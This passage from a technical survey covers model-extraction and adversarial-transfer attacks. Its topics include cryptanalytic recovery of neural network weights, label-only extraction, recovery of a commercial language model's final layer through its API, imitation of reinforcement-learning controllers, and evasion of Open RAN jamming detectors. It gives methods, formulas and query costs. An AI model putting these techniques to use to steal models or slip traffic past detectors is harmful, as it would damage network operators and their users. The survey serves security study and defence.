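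Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) turned this idea into a working attack in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*. They borrowed from differential cryptanalysis, in which an attacker learns a cipher's secret key by making small changes to its inputs. Their largest target had 100,480 parameters and classified images of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard dataset. The attack used about 3 million (2^21.5) queries and took less than an hour. The copy's output never differed from the original's by more than about 0.00000003. The paper also reports that an earlier method by Jagielski and colleagues used 1.2 million queries on a network of that size, but its copy's output could differ from the original's by more than 30.

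The attack used about 30 queries per parameter to produce a nearly perfect copy, but the conditions favored the attacker, who knew the architecture, could submit any numbers as input, and received the network's raw output at 64-bit precision.

Depth was the main obstacle. The work of finding the signs grew exponentially with the number of neurons until Canales-Martínez, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2023) introduced a faster method in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*. They applied it to an image classifier with eight hidden layers and about 1.2 million parameters. But Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Deep*, point out that this experiment took the signatures as given, and that the existing method for finding them failed beyond the third layer.

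Liu and colleagues fixed much of that problem and recovered networks with eight hidden layers from start to finish. The networks were very narrow, with eight neurons per layer, and the copy was accurate on about 73% of the input space. When the researchers doubled the width to 16 neurons, the attack stalled at the seventh layer.

Their results also show that the share of weights recovered can overstate how closely a copy matches the original. In a separate test, they attacked each layer assuming all earlier layers were already known. On one network they recovered 99.7% of the weights that could affect the output, but the missing weights still affected the output on about a quarter of the input space. Doubling the number of creases examined raised the unaffected share of the input space only from 74.1% to 74.8%. Some weights can't be recovered with any number of queries, because the neuron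 that feeds them is always off wherever the next neuron switches.

Researchers have extended the approach to related designs. *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (2025) reports that extracting networks with 31,000 to 39,000 parameters took 2.4 to 4.1 million queries. These networks use PReLU, a variant of ReLU that lets part of each negative number through. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) lists 2026 attacks on convolutional networks, the standard design for images.

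### Exact recovery from labels alone

When the interface returns only labels, the attacker can observe only the decision boundary, so most creases are hidden. The boundary is also made of flat pieces, and it bends where it crosses a crease. To find the boundary, the attacker takes two inputs with different labels and repeatedly halves the distance between them. They then follow the boundary to a bend and measure its tilt on both sides. Combining the measurements from many bends that belong to the same neuron gives that neuron's signature.

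The first attack of this kind, by Chen and colleagues in 2024, took exponential time. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024), also led by Carlini, brought the cost down to polynomial time, meaning that it grows as a fixed power of the network's size. ("Hard-label" is the cryptographers' term for label-only access.)

Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, disputed the claim that hard-label extraction takes only polynomial effort. The attack requires every neuron to switch on or off at some input the attacker can reach. In trained networks, they found neurons that were always on, or so nearly always on that the number of queries needed to observe one switching off grew exponentially with depth. Such a neuron leaves no bend in the network's function for the attacker to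 find, yet its weights affect every later layer. They proposed using the bends caused by the next layer to measure the combined effect of that layer and the neuron. The resulting copy gives the same answers as the original as long as those neurons stay on.

In September 2026, Ito, Miura and Todo, in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, were the first to run a label-only attack from start to finish on a deep network trained on real data. Much of the progress came from a method that works out signs from bends already collected, without further queries. In a test that supplied exact signatures, this method found 506 of 510 signs from 50 bends per neuron, compared with 337 for the older method. *Normal Alignment* (2026), from the same month, presents another improved way to recover signs.

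The four networks in the full attack had 16 neurons in each of four or six hidden layers, and classified images of digits or clothing. Ito and colleagues recovered every neuron except those that were rarely or never active. The copies agreed with the originals on 98.5% to 100% of test inputs, but these inputs were random noise, so the agreement on real images is unknown.

The attack used about 5.3 billion queries for the networks with four hidden layers and 106 billion for those with six. At 1,000 queries a second, that would take two months for the smaller networks and more than three years for the larger ones. The smaller networks have about 13,500 parameters, so the attack used nearly 400,000 queries per parameter, compared with about 30 for Carlini and colleagues, who used raw outputs.

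The attack used nearly all its queries to collect bends in the boundary, at roughly 265,000 queries per bend. Each bend takes so many because the attacker needs a separate search along each of the 784 input values to measure the boundary's tilt. A traffic classifier with a dozen features should need far fewer queries per bend. If the number of bends stayed the same, the total would fall from 5.3 billion queries to about 80 million, which is still far more than a partner could plausibly send to an analytics interface.

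Exact recovery from labels is therefore mainly of theoretical interest for network models. It also requires input values of any size at very high precision, but traffic features such as link counts are bounded whole numbers. The loop's 99% fidelity for about 100,000 labels is a more realistic threat, provided that the copy does not disagree with the original on the inputs the attacker cares about.

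### One layer of a commercial language model

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, a 2024 paper by Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, describes recovering the last layer of a far larger model with a method close to equation solving. This layer turns a list of h internal numbers into a score for every word fragment in the vocabulary. The vocabulary has tens of thousands of entries and h is much smaller, so all possible lists of scores lie in a space of only h dimensions. An attacker who collects more than h such lists can find h by counting the dimensions they span. The attacker can also use the lists to recover the layer's weights, up to a change of coordinates.

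The researchers recovered this layer from two of OpenAI's smaller models, ada and babbage, for less than $20. They also found the internal width of GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that recovering its last layer would cost less than $2,000. The interface did not return full lists of scores, so they reconstructed them using an option that let callers raise or lower the scores of chosen fragments. The attack did not produce a working copy because it did not recover the earlier layers. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after hearing of the attack, and OpenAI restricted how callers could combine the score-adjustment option with the returned probabilities.

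### Controllers trained by reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a controller learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as possible over time. In the energy-saving example with two suburban cells, the reward might be the power saved minus a penalty for every dropped connection. The trained controller is a policy π, which assigns an action to each state of the network, for example switching the capacity cell off when load is low.

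The attacker records states and actions, (s₁, π(s₁)), (s₂, π(s₂)), and so on, and trains a surrogate to choose the same actions. This is imitation learning, and it differs from the query loop in who picks the inputs. The states come from the running system and depend partly on the controller's own earlier decisions. The fidelity that the attacker can measure is therefore

Pr[g(s) = π(s)], for states s that arise while π is in control

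If the controller always switches the capacity cell on before load reaches 60%, the records contain no state in which the cell is off and load is at 90%. The surrogate's action in that state is a guess, but an attacker who wants to force the network into unusual conditions needs to know what the controller would do in such states.

In *Stealing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Fun and Profit*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2020) copied policies using only states and actions, without scores or knowledge of the architecture. They argued that different training algorithms produce controllers with recognisably different patterns of action, so they first trained a classifier to identify the target's algorithm from its sequence of actions. They then used an algorithm of the same family to train the surrogate against a second model, which was trained to distinguish the surrogate's behaviour from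 the target's. The copies matched the targets' performance and reached 97% fidelity. However, the attackers could run the target repeatedly from different starting conditions, which nobody outside the operator can do with a live mobile network.

Behzadan and Hsu (2019), in *Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation*, found that more records gave more useful copies. Their targets balanced a pole on a moving cart, a standard beginner's problem, and the attacker recorded 1,000, 2,500 or 5,000 steps. The attacker also had a replica of the environment and could see the rewards. For one target, inputs designed to mislead a copy made from 5,000 records also misled the original about 175 times in 500 steps, compared with about three times for a copy made from 1,000 records.

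The time needed to collect 5,000 records depends on how often the controller acts. An xApp making ten decisions a second would produce them in under ten minutes. An rApp that makes one decision every 15 minutes would take 52 days, and many of those records would be near-duplicates from nights with little traffic.

Sajid, Shen and Shoukry (2023), in *Model Extraction Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning Based Controllers*, set a stricter goal of building a surrogate whose error stays below a chosen limit in every state. They note that observations alone are not enough, because the attacker never sees some states. Their attacker also knows approximately what the reward is and how the system responds to actions. Before observing anything, the attacker works out which policies training could have produced, then uses the observations to narrow the list.

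Someone in the industry could probably guess much of the reward function for saving energy. The calculation is a bigger obstacle because it samples possible parameter values on a grid. With ten values for each of 20 parameters, the grid would have 10^20 combinations, and even a small neural network has hundreds of parameters.

An attacker with devices on the network can also influence which states occur. They could add traffic to the coverage cell in small steps to find the load at which the controller wakes the other cell. Each step is in effect a query, although the attacker has to wait for the controller to act, and other subscribers' traffic adds noise to the result.

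### What makes extraction hard

The number of queries needed to copy a model depends more on the shape of its decision boundary than on the size of its input space. Twenty features with ten possible values each give 10^20 inputs, but an attacker can recover a logistic model with those features from only 21 answers that include confidence scores. Tramèr and colleagues copied a face-recognition model with 412,160 parameters using a tenth as many queries, and the copy's probabilities differed from the original's by only about 0.001. If a detector's boundary has many separate pockets, the attacker has to find each one.

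Retraining limits the time an attacker has to copy a model. *The Challenges in SDN/ML Based Network Security* (2018), a survey of machine learning in software-controlled networks, notes that operators may retune their models daily, and gives this as a reason for attackers not to aim for a perfect copy. Retraining partway through the attack also disrupts equation solving, because combining answers from two versions of a model can produce parameters that match neither. But an attacker can easily send 41 queries between two nightly updates. If the new version behaves much like the old one, the attacker can also update the existing surrogate with a few more queries.

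Hidden preprocessing means that the model receives different inputs from those the attacker sends. Simple rescaling hardly affects extraction, since the attacker can treat it as part of the weights. Sorting values into bins makes extraction harder. Amazon's service did this by default, so Tramèr and colleagues had to search each feature's range for the points where the output jumped. Extracting a model with two raw features took 278 queries in total, while three would have been enough without binning.

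That attacker could at least set each raw feature directly. In a network, a feature such as "number of incoming links in the last minute" depends on what other devices do, and the attacker may not know when the minute begins.

A model that uses past inputs can also be harder to extract. A forecaster that uses the last 24 hourly readings of ten measurements has 240 inputs, so an attacker would need 241 independent answers to determine even a simple linear version. This is easy if the interface accepts the whole history with each request. If the forecaster takes its history from live telemetry, the attacker can't reset it, and two identical requests an hour apart may get different answers. The attacker then has to record the same telemetry as the forecaster and wait ten days to collect 241 hourly answers, or longer if one day looks much like the next.

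## Why attacks built on a copy work on the original

An attacker with a surrogate can use its gradients to compute perturbations and test a million altered inputs on it overnight, without querying the target or appearing in the operator's logs. These tests only predict how the target will respond, so the attack's success depends on how well the perturbations transfer.

### Adversarial and universal perturbations

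Take an input x that a model correctly labels y. The attacker looks for the perturbation η that raises the model's loss J the most without exceeding a size limit ε:

maximise J(θ, x + η, y), subject to ‖η‖ₚ ≤ ε and x + η ∈ Φ

The attack succeeds if the model no longer gives x + η the label y. Here θ stands for the model's parameters and Φ for the set of inputs that can occur. For traffic, Φ excludes negative packet counts and any flow too altered to be useful to the botnet. The subscript p specifies how the size of η is measured: the largest change to any one feature (p = ∞), the straight-line distance (p = 2) or the sum of the absolute changes (p = 1).

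Over a small step the loss is close to a straight line, so

J(θ, x + η, y) ≈ J(θ, x, y) + η · ∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)

and the attacker only needs the η that makes the last term largest. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, give the solution for each measure. With p = ∞, it is the sign formula that Benzaïd and Taleb used on their traffic detector. With p = 2, the step follows the gradient itself, η = ε∇J/‖∇J‖₂. With p = 1, the whole change goes into the features to which the loss is most sensitive. On strongly curved models, attackers usually take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each one, a method called projected gradient descent.

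These perturbations each suit one input. A program that has to alter telemetry before a controller reads it may have no time to compute a new one for every reading, and would be better served by a universal perturbation, a single change that works on most inputs. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues introduced the idea in *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016). Their perturbation v has to satisfy two conditions:

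‖v‖ₚ ≤ ξ and Pr[f(x + v) ≠ f(x)] ≥ 1 − δ, for x drawn from the usual inputs

The first condition limits the size of v to ξ. The second requires the fooling rate, the share of inputs whose label changes, to be at least 1 − δ. To find v, the researchers went through a set of images one by one. Whenever the current v failed on an image, they added the change needed to push that image across the boundary, then shrank v back to the limit. They stopped once v reached the required fooling rate on the set.

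*Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, reports that universal perturbations with at most 4% of an image's magnitude fooled leading classifiers about 80% of the time or more. A later survey, *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), adds that 2,000 images are enough to compute a universal perturbation that works about 50% of the time, and that these perturbations often transfer well between models.

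### The two-feature detector again

The detector with weights 2 and −1 and an intercept of 0.5 gives the point (0, 0) a score of 0.622. Suppose it labels any point scoring above 0.5 as malicious. The attacker has only the copy recovered from rounded scores, with weights of about 1.79 and −0.81 and an intercept of 0.41.

In a linear model, the shortest path to the decision boundary is parallel to the weight vector. From (0, 0), the shortest step to the copy's boundary is (−0.188, 0.085), which has length 0.206. On the true detector, this step lowers the log-odds from 0.5 to 0.039, for a score of 0.51, so the label is still "malicious". If the attacker makes the step 10% longer, the log-odds fall to −0.007 and the label changes. The longer step has length 0.227, compared with the 0.224 that an attacker with perfect knowledge of the detector would have needed.

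The rounding affects the sign method even less. The copy's weights have the same signs as the true ones, so both models give the same direction, down in the first feature and up in the second by equal amounts. The copy's only error is to underestimate the size of the change, giving 0.156 per feature when the detector requires 0.167.

A linear model also makes universal perturbations easy. The 10% longer step lowers every flow's log-odds by 0.507, so the model classifies as benign any malicious flow whose log-odds started below 0.507.

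This assumes that the first feature can go below zero, as it could if it measured the difference from an average. If it is a count, the attacker can only raise the second feature, and has to raise it to 0.5, a step more than twice as long as the unrestricted one. That figure is the same for the copy and the detector, so the limit on what the attacker can change lengthens the step far more than the errors in the copy do.

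### Aligned gradients

Demontis and colleagues used the same straight-line approximation to work out how much damage a surrogate's perturbation does to the target. With p = 2, the target's loss rises by about

ε · ‖∇J_f‖₂ · cos φ

where ∇J_f is the target's gradient and φ is the angle between it and the surrogate's gradient. If the two gradients point the same way, the attacker does as well as someone with white-box access. At 60 degrees they get half the effect, and at 90 degrees none. In the two-feature example the angle is about 2 degrees.

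When inputs have many features, a surrogate's gradient is useful to an attacker even if it matches the target's poorly. Two random directions in a space of 784 pixels almost always have a cosine between −0.1 and 0.1, so a perturbation along a surrogate gradient that has a cosine of 0.3 with the target's is far more damaging than random noise of the same size.

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, found evidence of such alignment between the gradients of copies and their originals. They compared the signs of the two gradients at each pixel in 10,000 images of handwritten digits. The signs matched more often than chance in the middle of the image, where the digit is, and attacks built on copies with fewer matches transferred less well.

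"Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning" describes an attack that used only the labels a service returned. The researchers had the company MetaMind's service train a digit classifier, then built one surrogate from 150 real digits and another from 100 they had drawn on a laptop trackpad. They altered these digits to create further queries. The surrogates classified only 81% and 67% of test digits correctly, but perturbations computed on them made the service misclassify 84% and 79% of digits. Against Amazon's and Google's services, perturbations computed on logistic regression surrogates trained with 800 queries caused misclassification rates of 96% and 89%.

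Those perturbations were large, changing every pixel by up to 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Against a classifier that the researchers trained themselves, increasing the perturbation size from 0.25 to 0.5 raised one surrogate's success rate from 22% to 85%. A botnet may not be able to change its traffic that much and still keep it working.

The formula's other factor, the size of the target's gradient, does not depend on the surrogate. When Papernot and colleagues trained a target on digits already altered by 0.3, perturbations of that size fooled the surrogate 94% of the time but the target only 1.3%. When they trained the target on digits altered by only 0.15, perturbations of 0.3 fooled it 10% of the time if computed on the target itself and 39% if computed on a surrogate. The training had flattened the target's loss close to familiar images, so its gradient no longer showed the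 useful directions, but the surrogate's gradient still did.

### Simple surrogates and shared data

Demontis and colleagues found that attacks built on simple surrogates usually transfer better than attacks built on complex ones. A complex model's loss has many small bumps that depend on accidents of its training data, and an attacker following its gradient may stop on a bump that the target's loss does not have. They trained targets on 5,900 images of the digits 8 and 9, and surrogates on 5,900 different ones, without querying the targets. Attacks built on surrogates trained to be smoother did more damage on average, even when those surrogates had only a fifth of the data.

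The same pattern appeared in a test on Android malware, which is closer to network traffic because an altered app, like altered traffic, still has to work. The attacker could only add features to an app, such as permissions, and at most 30 of them. The two tests differed on random forests, which combine many decision trees. These were easy to mislead on digits, where the attack altered nearly every pixel and so reached some threshold in every tree, but much more robust on malware, where it altered only a few features.

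Later research complicates the advice to keep surrogates simple. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that image models hardened by training on adversarial examples make better surrogates, and that perturbations built on them transfer across many designs. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found strong transfer among hardened models but weak transfer outside that group. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranked 68 hardened models by robustness and found that the more robust ones were not reliably better surrogates. Hardening may therefore change which features a model relies on, and further hardening may add little benefit. The first two results remain hard to reconcile.

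Shared training data has inflated many published transfer rates. Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) point out in *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* that most earlier experiments trained the surrogate and the target on the same dataset with the same classes. They collected about two million images from the web and trained surrogates on a small part of them, without any overlap with the target's data. Universal perturbations computed on groups of three or four surrogates with about 25 classes lowered the targets' accuracy by 54% to 58%, compared with 58% to 72% when the data and classes were shared. Perturbations computed on a single two-class surrogate lowered accuracy by only 21%.

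Jalwana and colleagues also found two-class targets harder to fool than targets with 14 or 25 classes, which is mildly encouraging for operators whose detectors classify inputs as either "benign" or "malicious".

The most thorough recent test also used two-class models. For *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) trained 60 detectors that label a picture of a face real or fake. They used two attack methods to compute perturbations on each detector, then tried them on all the others. With both methods, the perturbations fooled the detector they were computed on more than 99% of the time, but on average they fooled another detector only 7% of the time with one method and 20% with the other.

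Under the first method, a shared network design best predicted transfer, adding 22 percentage points. Under the second, which looks for perturbations that survive small rotations and noise, shared pretraining (the general task a model learns before its final one) added 21 points and shared training data added 19. Alignment therefore depends on the attack as well as on the two models. Each detector was trained only once, so some of the variation may be chance.

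None of these surrogates was trained on the target's answers, so the low averages apply to an attacker who only guesses at a similar model.

### Intermediate features at the edge

Some systems split a neural network between an edge device, which runs the first layers, and a server, which runs the rest. The device sends its results, called intermediate features, to the server. Rossolini, Brau and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting edge features for transferable adversarial attacks in distributed machine learning*, tested what happens if an attacker can read those features in transit.

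They trained the surrogate to match the target at both points, by minimising

α‖f_e(x) − g_e(x)‖² + β · L(g(x), f(x))

where f_e and g_e are the first parts of the target and the surrogate, L measures the difference between their final answers, and α and β set the balance. The features travel as one long list of numbers, so the attacker first had to work out their original arrangement from which numbers tended to vary together.

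The targets classified small photographs into ten classes. Each surrogate learned from 5,000 images that the target had not trained on, and the researchers tested their attacks on another 5,000. The attacks changed each pixel by at most 8/255 of the brightness range, a tenth of what Papernot and colleagues allowed. Attacks built on a surrogate trained only on the target's answers fooled one target 61% of the time. Training the surrogate on the target's intermediate features as well raised this to 96%. The features also helped an attacker who never saw the target's answers and trained the surrogate on the correct labels instead.

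The gain depended on where the attacker split the surrogate. Moderate mismatches with the target's split did little harm, but matching features from deep in the target to an early layer of the surrogate made attacks transfer worse than ignoring the features did.

The experiment assumed that the attacker could intercept the features, and it did not break any encryption to get them. Rossolini and colleagues suggest that an attacker could get them through a side channel on the edge device or as a customer of a split model offered as a service, who receives the features legitimately. The customer route would suit a partner at an operator's edge interface. The test used photographs, so the size of the gain for radio or traffic measurements is unknown.

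### High fidelity without transfer

Even a copy with high fidelity may be useless for an attack. For example, a detector might flag flows with many packets, while the surrogate has learned to flag flows with many bytes. In ordinary traffic the two numbers rise and fall together, so the models almost always agree. But their gradients are at right angles, so an attacker who follows the surrogate will reduce the bytes in each packet without changing the number of packets, and the detector will still flag the flow.

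An attacker who can choose queries could discover the mistake with a few flows of many tiny packets, but one who only observes the model cannot. The observer may therefore end up with a copy that has high measured fidelity but produces attacks that transfer poorly to the original.

*Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) found a similar problem in real extractions. The researchers produced many slight variants of each stolen model. In some cases, the variants disagreed with one another on many individual inputs even though the copy agreed closely with its target overall. The researchers did not test whether adversarial perturbations transferred. *Are Spiking Neural Networks Harder to Steal?* (2026) sensibly measures agreement on test data, agreement on random inputs and transfer separately.

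Small differences between surrogates also make single attacks unpredictable. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) compared surrogates that differed only in their random starting weights. Among perturbations that fooled at least one target, the surrogates' predictions of which would transfer matched in only 27% of cases, or 14% when the attacker wanted a particular wrong label. An attacker may therefore know roughly how often an attack will work, but not whether a particular attempt will succeed.

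Still, attacks usually transfer better from a closer copy. Jagielski and colleagues recovered networks almost exactly in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2019), and every perturbation that worked on the copies also worked on the originals.

Papernot and colleagues wrote that a surrogate's accuracy was not strongly correlated with how well attacks transferred from it to the original, but they based this on only three surrogates for traffic signs. Across the nine designs they tried on digits, the correlation works out at about 0.88. Part of that correlation may come from differences in design, since the surrogates without convolutional layers, which suit images, had the lowest accuracy and the worst transfer. Rossolini and colleagues found that intermediate features raised transfer sharply while barely changing the surrogate's accuracy, so much of what makes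 a surrogate useful may not show up in its accuracy.

### Attacking without a copy

An attacker who can see the target's scores can estimate its gradient by changing each feature slightly and watching the score. This takes d + 1 queries for d features, or 785 for a 784-pixel image of a digit, and must be repeated for each step and each image. Papernot and colleagues trained a whole surrogate with 800 queries, without scores, and used it on 10,000 images. They also describe an attack by Xu and colleagues that evolved malware by trial and error, using a detector's scores, and needed six days of heavy querying to find 500 variants that evaded the detector.

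Direct attacks compare better on small models. With 12 features, estimating a gradient takes 13 queries, so a ten-step attack takes 130. If building a copy took 5,410 scored queries, the average for Tramèr and colleagues' small neural network, it would save queries only for an attacker with at least 42 flows to disguise. Someone who wants to slip a single flow past the detector has little reason to build one. A direct attack also uses the target's real responses, so it doesn't depend on transfer from a copy, but it sends the operator a long series of slightly altered malicious inputs.

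An attacker can also train a surrogate on public data without querying the target. Demontis and colleagues showed that this can work when the data closely resemble the target's, but an operator's telemetry may differ considerably from any public dataset. Many attackers would combine the methods, using a surrogate to find promising changes to the input and a few queries to test them on the target.

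| Approach | Queries to the target | Success against the target |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate trained on the target's labels (Papernot and colleagues) | 800 in total | 89% to 96% |
| Surrogate trained without the target's answers (Mamede and colleagues) | None | 7% or 20% on average, depending on the method |
| Surrogate trained on the target's answers, then guided by queries (Rossolini and colleagues) | 5,000 for training, then 11 to 22 per successful input | 74% to 92% |
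| The same, with intercepted features (Rossolini and colleagues) | 5,000 for training, then 5 to 7 per successful input | 94% to 100% |

The rows come from different tasks and allow perturbations of different sizes, so they give only a rough idea of the trade-off. Large perturbations account for some of the success in the first row.

Queries to the target can also make up for not knowing which surrogate to use. Mamede and colleagues calculated that at least one perturbation from a collection of surrogates would fool the target 64% of the time, far above the averages for single surrogates. The collection excluded surrogates with the target's design or its full training data. However, to find a perturbation that works, an attacker might have to try up to 80 versions of each image on the target and see the result each time. In a network, each failed version would give the operator another chance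 to notice the attack.

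## Experiments on Open RAN control applications

In *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps*, Gajjar, Khoja and colleagues (2025) measured how misled models affected a mobile network, which none of the experiments on copying and transfer described so far did. They copied an xApp that detects jamming and an rApp that saves power, computed perturbations on the copies, and measured how much worse users' connections became when the originals made the wrong decisions.

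### A hostile application on the controller

The attacker is an application that the operator has installed on the same RIC as the target. A supplier may have built it for the attack, or someone may have tampered with an honest supplier's software. Applications on a RIC share a database, where the attacker can read the target's inputs and decisions and alter telemetry before the target reads it. The O-RAN specifications require operators to limit what each application may read and write, so the attack usually depends on an operator setting these permissions too loosely. An rApp could also legitimately need write access if its job is to collect and prepare measurements for other rApps.

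The attacker has only black-box access to the target. In slides about the work, Gajjar and colleagues add that it may not query the target either. It has to copy by observation alone, with label-only access, in four steps:

1. Record the target's inputs along with its decisions.
2. Split the records into a training part and a validation part, with the same mix of decisions in both.
3. Train several surrogates of different designs on the first part, and stop each one when its results on the second part no longer improve.
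4. Keep the surrogate that agrees with the target most often on the second part.

The researchers call this agreement "cloning accuracy". It measures fidelity on ordinary records and is probably slightly too high, because the researchers used the same records to decide when to stop training and which surrogate to keep.

Gajjar and colleagues also describe attackers outside the RIC, such as a partner company that receives network analytics, but their experiments cover only the hostile application.

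### The jamming detector

The xApp detects whether a jammer is interfering with the signals phones send to the base station. Gajjar and colleagues attacked two versions of it. One uses a small convolutional network to classify spectrograms, which are pictures of a signal's strength at each moment and frequency. The other feeds four measurements into an even smaller network: signal strength relative to interference and noise, throughput, block error rate (the share of data blocks that arrive damaged), and the modulation and coding scheme, which determines how densely a device packs data into its signal and how much error protection it adds.

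The testbed had one base station, one user device and one jammer, all built from software radios that transmitted over the air. Its RIC was built from open-source code. When the xApp reported jamming, the base station adapted the coding scheme to the conditions. Otherwise it kept the scheme fixed.

The researchers made their copies using the xApp's decisions on 3,000 spectrograms, half of them with jamming. If the xApp classified one spectrogram every half second, an attacker could record that many decisions in 25 minutes. Jamming is rare in a real network, so an attacker who can only observe would normally need longer to collect enough examples of it. But this attacker wants to hide a jammer, so they presumably have one and could switch it on to produce those examples.

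One of the five surrogates had the same design as the target, three were standard image classifiers (DenseNet121, ResNet50 and MobileNetV2), and one had a single layer. For each surrogate, the researchers used the sign formula to compute a perturbation tailored to each spectrogram. They also computed one universal perturbation, which they added to every spectrogram. The perturbation size ε is the largest change to any pixel, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

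| Surrogate | Fidelity | Target's accuracy, tailored perturbations, ε = 0.2 | Target's accuracy, universal perturbation, ε = 0.2 | Target's accuracy, universal perturbation, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target's own design | 98.9% | 5.8% | 72.9% | 35.8% |
| DenseNet121 | 99.6% | 66.2% | 89.2% | 37.3% |
| ResNet50 | 98.8% | 50.3% | 93.3% | 76.4% |
| MobileNetV2 | 82.8% | 63.6% | 92.7% | 59.8% |
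| Single layer | 62.3% | 81.0% | 97.4% | 72.0% |

ResNet50 agreed with the target on almost every spectrogram, but at the largest size its universal perturbation did less damage than the single-layer model's. The single-layer model was a very poor copy of the target. Half the spectrograms were jammed, so a program that always gave the same answer would have had a fidelity of about 50%. The single-layer model's perturbation also changed pixels less, by an average of 0.122 compared with 0.168 for ResNet50's.

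The results for tailored perturbations may explain the reversal. At four of the five sizes tested, perturbations made with ResNet50 did more damage than those made with any other surrogate that differed in design from the target. ResNet50's gradients were evidently useful, but they probably pointed in different directions for different spectrograms, and a universal perturbation must use the same direction for all of them. A single-layer model has much the same gradient for every input, so this restriction matters less. The evidence for the reversal is limited, though, because it appeared only at ε = 0.5, the two surrogates were level at 0.3, and the researchers give one result for each surrogate without any measure of chance variation.

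Gajjar and colleagues' figures show universal perturbations beating tailored ones for only some copied designs when the average change per pixel is similar, although they write that this holds for every design. A universal perturbation of size 0.5 changes the average pixel slightly less than a tailored one of size 0.2, because it barely changes many pixels. In that comparison, the universal perturbation did better with DenseNet121, MobileNetV2 and the single layer, but much worse with ResNet50 and the target's own design.

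Much of the high fidelity may also be due to how easy the task was. The jammer was strong, and jammed spectrograms looked very different from clean ones. An attacker who operates the jammer knows which spectrograms are jammed and could train a detector on those correct labels without observing any of the xApp's decisions. If that detector and the xApp were each right 98% of the time, they would agree on at least 96% of spectrograms. Gajjar and colleagues did not test such a detector, so their results can't show how much the attacker gained from observing the xApp's decisions.

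The surrogates may also have benefited from overlap with the target's training data. The attacker observed 3,000 spectrograms, as many as the whole dataset contained, so some of them were probably used to train the target. Such overlap would inflate transfer, as Jalwana and colleagues found. For the version that reads measurements, the attacker observed 1,455 of the 2,910 records, and its surrogate reached 97.7% fidelity. The researchers report that a universal perturbation with a small average change also misled this version.

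### Keeping up with the control loop

An xApp has at most a second to act. The attacker has less time because it can alter a spectrogram only after the RIC has stored it and before the xApp reads it.

To tailor a perturbation to a new spectrogram, the attacker has to run the spectrogram forwards through the surrogate and then work backwards to get the gradient. On the researchers' equipment, this took 1.4 seconds with MobileNetV2 and 4 seconds with DenseNet121, even with the sign formula, the fastest of their four methods. By the time each perturbation was ready, the xApp was already processing a later spectrogram. The attack therefore missed 64.5% of the spectrograms with MobileNetV2 and 87.5% with DenseNet121, as one would expect if a new one arrived every half second. A universal perturbation avoids this delay because it is computed in advance.

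The delay comes from the large surrogates rather than from tailoring itself. In *System-level Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Intelligence in O-RAN*, Chiejina, Kim and colleagues (2024) had tailored perturbations to a version of the same xApp on a similar testbed. They computed the perturbations on the target itself, which has only about 164,000 parameters, and the attack was fast enough to reduce throughput. The full loop took 546 milliseconds, including 272 to fetch the radio samples and only 44 to classify the spectrogram. Even so, a five-step attack did slightly less harm than a one-step attack, and they attributed this to the extra time it took. An attacker with a small surrogate or faster hardware might therefore be fast enough without a universal perturbation.

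### Throughput and errors

For the live test, Gajjar and colleagues had the device send data to the base station and then switched on the jammer. Without an attack, the xApp recognised the jamming, and the base station adapted its coding scheme and kept errors low. When they added the universal perturbation, the xApp failed to recognise the jamming, so the base station kept to the fixed scheme, the block error rate rose and throughput fell. The tailored perturbations had an uneven effect, because the xApp still classified many unaltered spectrograms correctly. The researchers present these results as plotted distributions and do not state the size of the loss.

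This test used MobileNetV2 because DenseNet121 was too slow. A surrogate's speed matters for tailored perturbations, but a universal perturbation is equally quick to apply whichever surrogate produced it. DenseNet121's universal perturbation would probably have done more damage.

The table's accuracy figures don't measure how much jamming the attack hides. At 59.8% accuracy, the xApp would misclassify 402 of 1,000 spectrograms. It would miss 80% of the jamming if all those errors fell on the 500 jammed spectrograms, and none if they were all false alarms on clean ones. The live test shows that the xApp missed enough jamming to harm the connection.

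The harm also depended on how the testbed used the xApp. Commercial base stations normally adapt the coding scheme to signal quality continuously, without waiting for a jamming alarm. An operator would more likely use such an xApp to trigger a different response, such as moving to another frequency, and the harm from a missed alarm would then depend on how much that response would have helped.

The spectrogram version is also the less realistic of the two. The RIC needs raw radio samples to produce spectrograms, and in Chiejina and colleagues' system these take up 614,400 bytes for every 10 milliseconds of signal. Lacava, Bonati and colleagues (2025) say in *dApps* that moving such samples out of the radio access network is generally unfeasible because of security, privacy, timing and bandwidth. Mayhoub and colleagues note that xApps mostly use performance measurements, which are the second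 version's input. Gajjar and colleagues give far fewer results for that version, and their live test used only spectrograms.

### The power-saving rApp

The rApp has the same role as the control program in the suburban example. Each sector has one coverage cell and two capacity cells. A small convolutional network takes as input how much radio capacity is in use in these cells and in neighbouring ones, then selects one of six actions: switching the first capacity cell, the second, or both on or off.

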